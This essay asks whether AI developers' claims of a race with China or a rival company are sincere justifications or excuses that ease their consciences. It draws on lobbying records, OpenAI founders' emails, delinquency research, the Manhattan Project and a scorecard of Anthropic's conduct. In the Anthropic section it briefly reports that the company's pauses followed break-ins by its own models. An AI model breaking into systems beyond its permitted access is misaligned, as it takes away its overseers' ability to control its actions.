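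He also argues that good rules often help innovation. But much of the research he cites, including the review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, is about environmental regulation, and a rule can encourage cleaner technology without paying for itself.

Critics who call the AI race manufactured may mean that the claim of a race is useful to the people who make it, that it is false, or that the people who make it do not believe it. A claim can be useful and still be true and sincere.

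There is strong evidence that race rhetoric is useful to those who use it. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and in the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, energy and data centers, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a more general claim that many prominent promoters of the race "stand to benefit from it directly".

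The race claim is also useful because it can support opposite policies. Anthropic cites the race as a reason to keep chips from China, whereas Nvidia, which sells them, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that David Sacks cited the race to justify exporting advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All three could be sincere, because they disagree about what winning means. Sacks wants the world to run on American technology, while Anthropic wants democracies to build the most powerful AI first. But each policy also suits the business of a company that supports it.

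The evidence against the race claim is mixed. There is little sign that China is racing to build AGI, but American companies did not invent its ambitions in AI. Liu herself dates American fears to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Abiri quotes Xi telling officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies. Abiri also thinks Beijing may have eased its 2023 rules on generative AI to help Chinese companies compete, though he acknowledges that the government's reasons are hard to see from outside.

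A lobbyist also has to show that the rule he opposes would make America lose its lead, which is usually the least supported part of the claim. For example, a state law that covers every model sold in the state applies to Chinese sellers too. OpenAI's request about copyright had a clearer basis, because a Chinese developer might be free to train on books that an American one could not use.

The evidence that race claims are insincere is the weakest. The intelligence official's remark about a sales pitch is the most damaging evidence, but it is one person's judgment, and people also make sales pitches for things they believe in. Liu accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Nobody seems to have published confidential interviews from an AI company comparable to the interviews from BAT.

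### What companies told different audiences

Contradictory statements to different audiences would be better evidence of insincerity. If a company told senators that China was about to overtake it and told investors that no rival could catch up, it would be misleading one of the two groups. A difference in emphasis would not be enough to show insincerity, since people normally emphasize different things to different audiences.

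Meta, formerly Facebook, has the longest record of making such claims. In 2016 Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Liu calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. Two years later he warned senators about China. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race with China. Yet Meta told investors in its 2024 annual report that about a tenth of its revenue came from China, almost all of it from advertisers there trying to reach people in other countries.

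Meta tells legislators that Chinese companies are a threat, and it also sells them advertisements. It can do both without contradiction, because a Chinese shop that buys advertisements is not a rival AI laboratory, though it looks bad. Zuckerberg may also have changed his mind about China after he failed to get Facebook back into the country. The record shows that his warnings began when they were useful, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved them.

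Anthropic has been more consistent about China. It told the Senate that AI companies must put America's national security first, and in September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. It lost paying customers as a result, so the ban is good evidence of sincerity.

Anthropic's message on regulation has varied more. In March 2025 it wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and in September 2026 Amodei wanted AI development to slow down. The two positions can be compatible, since a company could want faster permits for power lines and slower progress toward self-improving AI. But an official who read only the 2025 request might not have guessed that the company would soon ask for restraint.

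OpenAI's message on regulation has changed the most. In May 2023, Altman suggested to the Senate that a new agency license the most powerful models. Within days, he told reporters in Europe that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI law, though he soon withdrew the threat. By 2025, he was asking senators not to slow the industry down. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that has raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

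Altman could have learned something in those years that changed his mind, and Brockman's political giving is not company policy. But if OpenAI now wants a slower pace, its leaders should stop paying to defeat candidates who would require one by law, because their donations would be better evidence of what they want than another statement.

Statements to investors deserve more attention than they have received, because a company can be sued for misleading them. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, so it will have to describe its competitors and its main business risks. If it names only American companies as serious competitors, its warnings to legislators about China will look less convincing. A Chinese laboratory could still endanger the United States without taking Anthropic's customers, but Anthropic would then have to explain why its accounts to investors and legislators differ.

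### What officials believed for themselves

Defenders of the companies can reply that officials did not need anyone to persuade them that China was a rival. Defense officials noticed China's 2017 plan as soon as it appeared. Biden's senior staff privately told Axios that they calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a security think tank that does not develop AI, argued that new AI rules would mostly hold back the United States because China has a history of evading its treaty obligations.

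Trump's behavior in September also supports this reply. When the heads of leading companies asked for a slower pace, he rejected their request and kept making the race claim. An official who only repeated what those companies wanted would have changed his position when they did. But Trump may have been listening to other companies, such as Meta and Nvidia, which had not asked for a slowdown.

Officials' fears and companies' lobbying can also strengthen each other. An official who distrusts China will listen to an executive who confirms his suspicions, and the executive will learn which argument works. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* observes that federal policy on AI "ran parallel" to the industry's lobbying. Companies may have persuaded officials, or both may have reached the same view separately.

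The defenders can add that several developers have asked for rules that would bind them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on self-improving AI. A company that uses China only as an excuse to avoid regulation would have little reason to do this. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) finds Anthropic's position incoherent because global rules would require China's cooperation, and Anthropic wants to withhold advanced chips from China. But governments can restrain a rival while negotiating with it, as the United States did when it signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union.

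These requests for regulation are good evidence against the charge that every developer makes the race claim to escape regulation. They are weaker evidence in defense of companies that have asked only for relief. They are also easier to make when Congress is unlikely to act. A stronger test of a company's sincerity will be whether it still supports a binding bill that has the votes to pass, without asking for an exception because of China.

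## Which came first, the reason or the decision?

Companies usually speak to legislators and investors after they have decided what they want, so their statements cannot show whether fear of a rival led anyone to start building AI or was only used to justify the decision later.

For Sykes and Matza, the reason has to come first, because it makes the act possible. They preferred "neutralization" for a justification that comes before the act and "rationalization" for one that comes after it, according to Kaptein and van Helvoort. Many researchers, including these two, now use the words interchangeably. This makes it easier to catalog excuses, but it leaves out whether an excuse came before or after the act.

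The criminologist Travis Hirschi objected in *Causes of Delinquency* (1969) that the excuse may well follow the act. A boy might hit someone in a temper and decide the next day that the victim deserved it. The excuse can still do harm by making the next fight easier. In 1984 Minor called this a hardening process.

In a 2005 review of five decades of neutralization research, Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes asked how anyone could neutralize something they had not yet done. They concluded that the theory is better at explaining why people continue or stop offending than why they begin.

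Maruna and Copes's question about which came first has an answer when people plan ahead. Unlike a boy who loses his temper, someone who spends months setting up a company has time to foresee that he will feel uneasy about it and to find a reason why he need not. So the founders of an AI company could be an exception even if Maruna and Copes are right about most delinquents.

### Studies that followed young people

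A single survey can show that people who accept excuses also break more rules, but not which came first. To find out, researchers survey the same people several times and check whether the excuses they accept in one survey predict their behavior in the next.

In 1994, Robert Agnew studied whether accepting excuses for violence leads to later violence, using two rounds of a national survey of young Americans who were 11 to 17 years old in early 1977. The rounds were a year apart and had 1,655 and 1,626 respondents. He measured neutralization with four items, which mostly concerned whether victims deserve what they get. Few of the young people approved of violence in general, but many thought it justified in particular situations. Agnew concluded that accepting such excuses contributed to later violence, especially among those who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends. Sykes and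 Matza's theory predicts the stronger effect among those who disapproved.

In *A causal model of neutralization acceptance and delinquency*, Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014) used data from a gang-prevention program to follow children from age 12 to 16. The children fell into four stable groups, and children who accepted more excuses also broke more rules. The researchers then fitted a statistical model and found a one-way effect of excuses on delinquency. They suggest that readiness to make excuses is a lasting difference between people, not just a response to an opportunity to offend. But if the groups were already stable at 12, whatever put a child in one of them happened before the study began.

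The strongest evidence for the opposite order comes from *Rationalizing Delinquency* (Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues, 2014), which followed 626 young people in New Hampshire and found that behavior changed attitudes much more than attitudes changed behavior. Two years earlier, Morris and Copes had found in Denver that accepting excuses predicted delinquency better than delinquency predicted accepting excuses. The studies may disagree partly because Rebellon and colleagues measured attitudes toward delinquency rather than acceptance of excuses. Agnew's results show that someone can disapprove of an act in general and still excuse it in particular cases.

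Even repeated surveys can miss the first offense. If a boy fights at 12, decides at 13 that his victim deserved it, and fights again at 14, a study that begins when he is 13 will miss the first fight and record the excuse as coming before the fighting.

The reason and the decision probably influence each other. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a 2026 review of research on prisoners, cites recent work in which antisocial behavior and moral disengagement (a broader term for the ways people switch off their own standards) reinforced each other as people grew up. *Neutralization* (2021), a handbook chapter, still lists the order as unsettled. None of these studies followed executives, and teenagers' fights are only distantly comparable to a company's decisions. Like Minor's survey of students, the studies are at most a hint that the race claim helps developers continue as well as start.

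### What OpenAI's founders wrote

OpenAI is one of the few companies with a public record of what its founders told one another before they began, because Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against the company made many of their emails public.

On the evening of May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation", according to the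 court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

Altman was making the replacement claim about seven months before he and his co-founders announced OpenAI. Earlier that year he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. So he stated the danger, gave a reason for building the technology anyway, and then co-founded OpenAI. Sykes and Matza describe the same order, and it counts against the suspicion that OpenAI thought of a rival only when it needed an excuse.

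Altman may have wanted to build AI before he thought about Google. His email moves from whether anyone can stop AI to who should build it within three sentences. In the email, he does not explain why Google would be worse or discuss whether a new laboratory would make Google hurry. He does promise that the project would support all regulation.

A month later, in the June 24 email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman proposed holding back a letter calling for regulation until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Musk answered, "Agree on all". Altman's reasoning was sensible, since people may listen more closely to someone who is building the technology, but by then he would also have a laboratory that the rules could restrict.

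The founders planned to limit themselves. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to a timeline that OpenAI published during the lawsuit. The rule suggests that they didn't think being better than Google was enough.

Soon after the announcement, someone warned the founders that their approach could increase the danger, and pointed to an essay that questioned whether AI should be open. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever discussed the essay in an email on January 2, 2016. He wrote that it would make sense to share less as they came closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup", as Internal Tech Emails shows. They took the warning about openness seriously, but it did not settle whether the world needed another laboratory.

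Musk explained his objection to Google in February 2016, writing that DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wrote this after OpenAI had started, but he may have believed it for years. In a 2023 podcast described in Fortune (2023), he recalled planning OpenAI as an open-source counterweight to Google and competing with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to recruit Sutskever. His memory of Google as the rival matches the emails, but within weeks of OpenAI's launch he had agreed that it should become less open.

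### The dispute over control and money

By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a new company. On September 20, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who had also helped found OpenAI, wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". For that reason, they argued, it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. (Tom's Hardware attributes the phrase "AGI dictatorship" to Musk, but Sutskever and Brockman wrote it when they described his concern.)

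They had doubts about Altman too. They did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, wrote that his stated reasons had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Finally, they admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had driven their own decisions, and that they had not objected to Musk's control because they thought their own shares were good enough.

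Musk replied that he had had enough. He said the others could either continue OpenAI as a nonprofit or do something on their own, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

The letter of September 20 is the best evidence in these emails that the fear of Google was sincere. Sutskever and Brockman applied the same fear to their own partner, at the risk of losing his money. Someone who only wanted an excuse to build AI would have had no reason to do that. But they also admitted ignoring the danger while they expected to profit. They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI, and did not blame the lapse on a race with Google.

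Over the next few years, Musk and Altman used the same rival to argue for different plans. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk argued for making OpenAI part of Tesla, which he called the only path that could even hope to "hold a candle to Google". In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis". In October 2020, Altman repeated Musk's phrase, writing that OpenAI could not hold a candle to DeepMind "without many billions of dollars".

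In 2015 the need to beat Google was a reason to start OpenAI as a nonprofit. It later became a reason for OpenAI to join Tesla, and then to raise billions. The same justification could support each step, so nobody needed a new one. This is closer to the persistence that Maruna and Copes emphasize, and to Hirschi's idea that an excuse makes the next act easier.

OpenAI's defense is that the facts had changed. In a March post, OpenAI (2024) explained that building AGI needed far more resources than the founders had first imagined. Musk had wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. If OpenAI aimed to keep up with Google, it was reasonable to want more money. But Altman had also wanted the technology to belong to the world, and Google's lead could not by itself justify giving up that goal instead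 of the attempt to keep up.

### What the trial settled

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million. On May 18, after three weeks of evidence, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

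The verdict therefore concerned whether the claim had met a deadline. According to Fortune (2026), if it had, the main question would have been whether the founders' messages had created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman had violated it. No court had to decide whether Google was really the worse alternative, or whether the founders built OpenAI because they feared Google.

Lawyers also showed the jury diary entries and text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A diary may be better evidence of motive than an email, because its writer usually isn't trying to persuade anyone else. But both sides were fighting over a promise and a fortune, so they had little reason to search the diaries for when someone first thought of a rival.

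### Why the rival kept changing

Google was only the first in a series of worse alternatives.

| When | Who | Worse alternative | What it was a reason for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman | Google | Starting OpenAI |
| 2017 | Altman, to American officials | China | Government money for OpenAI |
| 2020 | Altman | DeepMind | Raising many billions |
| 2023 | Musk | OpenAI | Starting xAI |
| 2024 | Amodei | Authoritarian states | Keeping democracies ahead in AI |

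Musk's part in this series is the clearest. Fortune (2023) reports that he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, complained about what it had become, and then started a company that offers a rival to ChatGPT.

Anthropic's case is less clear. Its founders left OpenAI, which implies that they thought they could do better, but not that they saw OpenAI as a danger they had to beat. Jacob Coxon's complaint about excessive fear of OpenAI and China shows how people used the argument in 2026, but Anthropic's founders may have had other reasons five years earlier.

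Some of these changes had a factual basis. In 2015 Google owned DeepMind and was competing for the best researchers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone who distrusted the company had more reason to worry about it. Chinese laboratories are now only months behind American ones, which makes them a more serious concern than when OpenAI began.

Altman's 2017 warning about China is harder to explain in this way. That year his co-founders' letter named Hassabis as the possible dictator, while Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He had used almost the same words in 2015 to describe his own plan. He could have feared both Google and China, but naming China suited his audience, because American officials were more likely to fund a race against China than one against an American company.

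If facts about rivals drive these decisions, a change in the facts should sometimes weaken the case for building. OpenAI's success was one such change. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and by early 2023 many people thought OpenAI was ahead. It did not use its lead to slow down. Its defenders can answer that a company that slows down soon loses its lead, and that nobody had yet built the general AI that Altman did not want Google to build first. This is reasonable, but it makes being ahead a reason to continue, just as being behind had been.

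By September 2026, leaders at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all supported a coordinated slowdown, so the people OpenAI's founders had once feared now wanted much the same thing as OpenAI. If they meant it, each had less reason to hurry because of the others. Their support is some evidence that their view of a rival can change what they do, not only what they say. It also leaves China as the main rival they can cite as a reason to hurry, along with companies that have not agreed to slow down.

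### What the emails can show

The emails show when the founders wrote a reason down, but not that the reason caused the decision. An honest person who sees a danger and decides to build anyway will think of his justification before he acts, and so will someone who is quieting his conscience. Finding that the reason came first therefore does not confirm Sykes and Matza's theory.

A better test is to ask what the founders would have done without the reason. If Altman would have dropped his plan had Google given up AI research in June 2015, fear of Google was a real cause of OpenAI. If he would have gone ahead anyway, that fear only made the decision easier to defend. In his email of June 24, he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment", which he could have wanted even if Google had never existed. But he also thought this was the safest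 version of the future, so he may still have been comparing his plan with a more dangerous alternative.

The emails were also selected by the two sides in a lawsuit. OpenAI released some of them in the post announcing that it would ask the court to dismiss the case. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a reader's compilation, notes that OpenAI published more in December 2024. Musk's side chose what to file for its own reasons. A missing argument may therefore be in an email that neither side wanted to use, or the founders may never have written it down. Musk first answered Altman by suggesting a conversation, and whatever they said in it could matter more than the surviving emails.

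The most useful document would date from before May 25, 2015. If it showed Altman telling a friend that he wanted to build AI, without mentioning Google, then his wish to build it would have come before his fear of Google. If it showed that he had first looked for a way to stop or delay AI and had given up only when he found none, his fear of Google would look much more like the reason he started.

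## Whether calling a reason a neutralization refutes it

A letter showing that Altman wanted to build AI before he thought of Google would reveal something about his motives, but it would not show that he was wrong about Google.

Sykes and Matza separated whether a reason is true from how a delinquent uses it. When a delinquent blamed a bad neighborhood for his actions, they wrote, it was "not the validity of this orientation that concerns us" but the way it deflected blame. They made the same point about delinquents who call the police corrupt. They also noted that a delinquent who blames his surroundings sounds much like a sociologist explaining delinquency, so if calling his explanation a neutralization proved it false, a good deal of sociology would be false too.

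A critic can show that the race claim eases developers' consciences without knowing whether a worse rival exists or would gain if the developers stopped.

### What the origin of a belief can show

Someone who rejects a claim only because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) discusses people who object to smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. Their objection fails because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and scientists would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

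In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she will otherwise lose the election. Her motive does not make the position wrong, just as her courage would not make it right if she had taken it despite losing campaign money.

A better argument against a belief is that the person would have held it even if it were false. Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for an attempt to undermine a belief by exposing its historical or psychological origins. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which a man learns that he believes Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo only because somebody once slipped him a pill. He should now doubt the belief, since the pill would have worked even if Napoleon had won. But Napoleon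 did lose, and the man can confirm this in a history book.

McBrayer also describes a driver who thinks his tank is full because the fuel gauge reads "full". If he learns that the wire between the tank and the gauge is cut, he no longer has a reason to think the tank is full, but he has no reason to think it is empty either. He should conclude that it is empty only if he learns that the gauge works backwards.

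An executive who would lose a fortune by slowing down might say that a dangerous rival was close behind whether or not one was. If so, his saying it is poor evidence that a rival is close. To conclude that no rival is close, a critic would have to show that executives are usually wrong about this. Klement thinks sources that are usually wrong are rare. He calls wishful thinking unreliable, but sees little reason to suppose that it produces more false beliefs than true ones.

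The executive may also have better evidence than his own fears. The chemist August Kekulé is said to have got the idea that benzene is a ring from a dream about a snake eating its tail, and he later confirmed it by experiment. Nobody could have refuted his experiments by pointing to the dream. Similarly, independent estimates of how far China trails in AI would be just as reliable even if every executive who cited them had a selfish motive.

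Debunking works better against claims that outsiders can't check. The best target is probably each developer's belief that it is the careful one. They can't all be right, so at least some of them would believe this whether or not it was true.

### Three executives who say the same thing

Suppose that three executives each say, "If we stopped, someone worse would build it."

- One is right. A worse rival would take his place, his own work lowers the total risk, and he has looked for safer options. He has a sound justification.
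- Another is sincere but mistaken. He has misjudged his rivals, or has not noticed that he is making them hurry.
- The last accepts that he should not expose people to grave risk, feels uneasy about doing so, and repeats the sentence because it makes the unease go away.

Only the uneasy executive is neutralizing. His reason may be true, since a person can quiet his conscience with a good reason as well as a bad one. He differs from the justified executive in how he uses it. If the reason turned out to be false, the justified executive would have to reconsider his work, while the uneasy one would need another reason to quiet his conscience.

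Guilt suggests neutralization, whereas people with a sincere conviction tend to react to punishment as martyrs, like Sykes and Matza's examples of early Christians and conscientious objectors. This test is weak in the case of AI, because few executives face punishment and a successful neutralization may leave no visible guilt. A justified person can also feel terrible, as the visitor in Williams's example surely would after shooting a captive.

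The distinction affects how a critic should respond. Kaptein and van Helvoort suggest confronting people with the facts when they distort them, and convincing people that a norm matters when they deny it. Facts about rivals should change the mistaken executive's mind but may have little effect on the uneasy one, who already accepts the norm and can find another excuse.

An excuse may be harmless. In their review, Maruna and Copes rejected the idea that all excuses are bad and that people can reform only by accepting complete responsibility. Maruna and Mann (2006) argue in *Fundamental Attribution Error?* that making excuses is normal and often healthy, and that the causes people blame are often real. They propose treating an offender's excuses as clues to what puts him at risk of offending. If a man says he hit someone because he was drunk, for example, he should probably drink less. Similarly,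 an executive who blames competition for his company's carelessness may be making an excuse, but he has also identified something governments could change.

### Five tests

Nobody can read an executive's mind, but his conduct gives some indication of whether the reason he states is the one that guides him. It helps to ask:

- If the reason stopped being true, would he change what he does?
- Does he choose the least dangerous way to achieve what he says he wants?
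- Does he make sacrifices to remove the reason, for instance by seeking an agreement with his rivals?
- Would he accept the same reason from a rival?
- Did he say in advance what would make him stop?

These questions test whether he means the reason, not whether it is a good one. The mistaken executive could pass all five.

### When the German bomb stopped being a reason

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a good case for the first test because its original reason disappeared while the work continued. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first.

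Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was one of them. Miller (2005), in *Leaving Manhatten Project*, quotes his recollection that he gradually "worked out a rationale" for studying the bomb. He "convinced" himself that the only way to stop Germany from using one was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, a conversation from 1989, reaching this view took him months. In August 1939 he asked his old professor in Poland for advice. The professor said he would not do such work himself but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Germany invaded Poland days later, and Rotblat put his scruples aside.

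Rotblat's description of his own reasoning closely fits the pattern of neutralization. He had a norm, felt torn about breaking it, and found a reason before he acted. But he left when the reason no longer held. In late 1944 James Chadwick, head of the British team, told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat also recalls being shocked that March when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets (*Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir). Jeremy Bernstein wrote in The New York Review of Books that Rotblat told him he had left because of the news about Germany, not this remark.

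Most of his colleagues stayed. Rotblat thought that the majority had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. If he was right, they had nothing to neutralize. The scientists who did have scruples gave him several reasons for staying:

| Reason for staying | How well it fits neutralization |
|---|---|
| They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the first test | Well, because they saw a moral question and put it off until they had finished the work it was about |
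| The bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan | Uncertain, because this was a new justification that could have been sound |
| They thought the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers | Poorly, because they admitted they were acting against their own judgment |

Four decades later, Rotblat was describing people he disagreed with. Security officers had also forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he had to rely on conversations from before his decision or long after it.

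Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, reports that Robert Wilson, who led a physics division at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, shared Rotblat's early misgivings and organized meetings about the bomb's effect on civilization. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued at these meetings that the work should continue even after Germany's defeat. He said the world had to see how terrible the bomb was before it could find ways to control it, and Wilson let himself be persuaded.

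Years later, he recalled that "nobody slowed up a bit" after Germany surrendered in May 1945. He said he would have liked to stop and could not understand why he hadn't. He also wrote that the thought of stopping had never occurred to him, and that as far as he knew none of his friends had raised the question. His account is hard to reconcile with the meetings. Perhaps he forgot Oppenheimer's argument, or perhaps it satisfied him so completely that he never returned to the question, which is how a successful neutralization would work.

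The test has several weaknesses even in this case. It works only if people know that their reason has failed. Lamperti notes that officials did not share the intelligence about Germany with the scientists at Los Alamos, although it became generally understood. Germany's surrender is a fairer date to judge them by, since nobody could have missed it.

It is also hard to prove that a rival is not close, so an AI developer who demands certainty about this will never have to stop. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress, but Groves would not accept this as final while any doubt remained. Rotblat suspected soon after he arrived in early 1944 that Germany could not match the enormous American effort, but he stayed for most of the year because the Germans might have found a shortcut.

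His departure may also have had other causes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the project pushed Rotblat out. Groves was worried that foreign scientists would take secrets home, and it suited Chadwick to remove non-British members from his team. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and his wife was trapped in Poland. Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, warned that he had left out personal matters, and that this "does not mean that they are unimportant".

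If Rotblat did leave because of the news about Germany, he was sincere, and his mistake about the danger had been reasonable. Lamperti thinks in hindsight that the Allies should not have built the bomb, but he does not see how anyone could have justified deciding against it in 1940 or 1941. Fear of Germany explains why many of the others started but not why they continued. Their continuing doesn't show that the fear was ever a pretext.

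### What the other tests can show

Isidor Rabi, another physicist who wanted to defeat Hitler, turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos. He was working on radar and told Oppenheimer that the Allies could lose the war without enough of it. He also disliked bombing, and his wife did not want to move. Radar was a less terrible way to pursue the aim he shared with the bomb's builders, and it turned out to be more useful against Germany.

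Someone who ignores a safer option that would work just as well probably has another motive. But outsiders may not know which options were available, and the safest may also be the least effective. Radar, for example, was safer than an atomic bomb, but if Germany had built a bomb, radar could not have deterred its use.

Rabi also tried to remove the reason for a race. In 1949 he and Enrico Fermi advised the American government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb. They wanted the president to invite every country to pledge not to develop one. They argued that the United States could detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. The government developed the hydrogen bomb anyway, and the Soviet Union followed.

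An offer like this is good evidence of sincerity if the speaker would lose something if it were accepted, but weak evidence if he expects a refusal. Failing to make an offer means little for an engineer, who can't negotiate with China, but much more for a chief executive who meets presidents.

Asking whether a speaker would accept his own reason from a rival can expose special pleading. If an executive says that he must build AI because his rivals are reckless, he should be able to explain why they could not justify building it by saying the same about him. He may have a good answer, just as a police officer can consistently object to a burglar breaking down a door and still break one down himself. But he should cite a difference that outsiders can verify, which they cannot do with a claim like "we are the responsible ones."

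Stating a stopping condition in advance makes it harder to invent a new reason for continuing later. Rotblat's rationale contained such a condition, because a bomb meant only to deter Germany had no purpose if Germany had no bomb. But the condition doesn't bind anyone, and a sincere person may drop it because he has learned something new. Someone who never stated a condition may have planned poorly rather than acted in bad faith.

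### Anthropic's record

Anthropic is a suitable test case because it has published so much about its reasons. The reason examined here is Amodei's claim that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

| Test | Evidence that the reason guides Anthropic | Evidence that it does not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes when the reason fails | Promises to delay some models if it has a clear lead | The promise ends when any competitor is close, including an American one | No result yet |
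| Uses the least dangerous means | Gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, and paused risky training | Produced training environments faster than it could vet them | Mixed |
| Makes sacrifices to remove the reason | Accepted outside evaluators on its own and asked for a legal limit on self-improving AI | Has given up little so far for an agreement, and wants chip controls that may make China less willing to sign one | Leans toward passing |
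| Would accept the reason from a rival | Wants rules that bind itself too, and can point to repression in China | Any company that thinks itself careful could use its argument for staying in the race | Mixed |
| Said in advance what would stop it | Set conditions for delay, and Amodei says it would stop if safe AI seemed impossible | Dropped its 2023 promise to pause, and has not said what would show that safe AI is impossible | Leans toward failing |

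The first test has no result because Chinese laboratories are still only months behind, so the reason has not failed. Anthropic's pauses in the summer followed break-ins by its own models, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to news about China.

The hardest question about Anthropic's means is why it has to compete for first place. Keeping democracies ahead requires a company in a democracy to lead, and there are several such companies. Anthropic answers that it sets an example for its competitors, but this is a different reason. It concerns American rivals, not authoritarian states, and needs its own evidence.

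Anthropic's sacrifices, chiefly its request for limits on its own work, are the best evidence that it is sincere. Its ban on selling to Chinese-owned companies does not count as such evidence, because the ban shows that Anthropic fears China but was not an attempt to end the race.

Anthropic does worst on the test of whether it has said what evidence would make it stop, though it needs no rival's consent to publish this. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether Evan Hubinger's doubts about its progress on alignment count toward Amodei's condition. A defender can reply that the 2023 promise shows how easily a company can commit to the wrong condition, but Anthropic could still publish a provisional one and explain any later change.

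The results fit a sincere company better than a cynical one, but they do not show that fear of China determines how fast the company moves. They also do not show whether Amodei, or anyone who works for him, is using the race to quiet his own doubts. A company's conduct depends on many people's decisions, and an executive who is quieting doubts could vote the same way as one who is justified in citing the race.

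### Whether anything could count against the charge

A defender may complain that critics have made the theory impossible to refute. The critics call a company's reason for racing a neutralization, and if the company pauses instead, they call the pause a good deed that it will use as moral credit for racing later.

The catalog of techniques strengthens this complaint, because nearly any defense matches some entry. Kaptein and van Helvoort even include "This is just who I am", which they treat as the last step before a confession.

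Probability theory sets a limit on what a critic can claim. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is neutralizing. After a serious accident, he expects a sincere company to pause 80% of the time. He expects a neutralizing company to pause 60% of the time, because it also fears lawsuits. If the company pauses, the chance that it is neutralizing falls to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%.

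If it carries on, the chance rises to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67%.

The pause is evidence of sincerity, though weak. A critic who becomes more suspicious when the company races has to become less suspicious when it pauses. He can avoid this only by saying that sincere and neutralizing companies are equally likely to pause, but then racing isn't evidence against the company either.

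Evidence could refute the theory itself. Sykes and Matza held that the excuse helps to make the act possible, so the theory is wrong about people who accept a norm but break it just as often when they have no excuse available. This is hard to test because a person who loses one excuse may quickly find another, as a hit man could. If a critic allows for an unlimited supply of excuses, no test could refute the theory.

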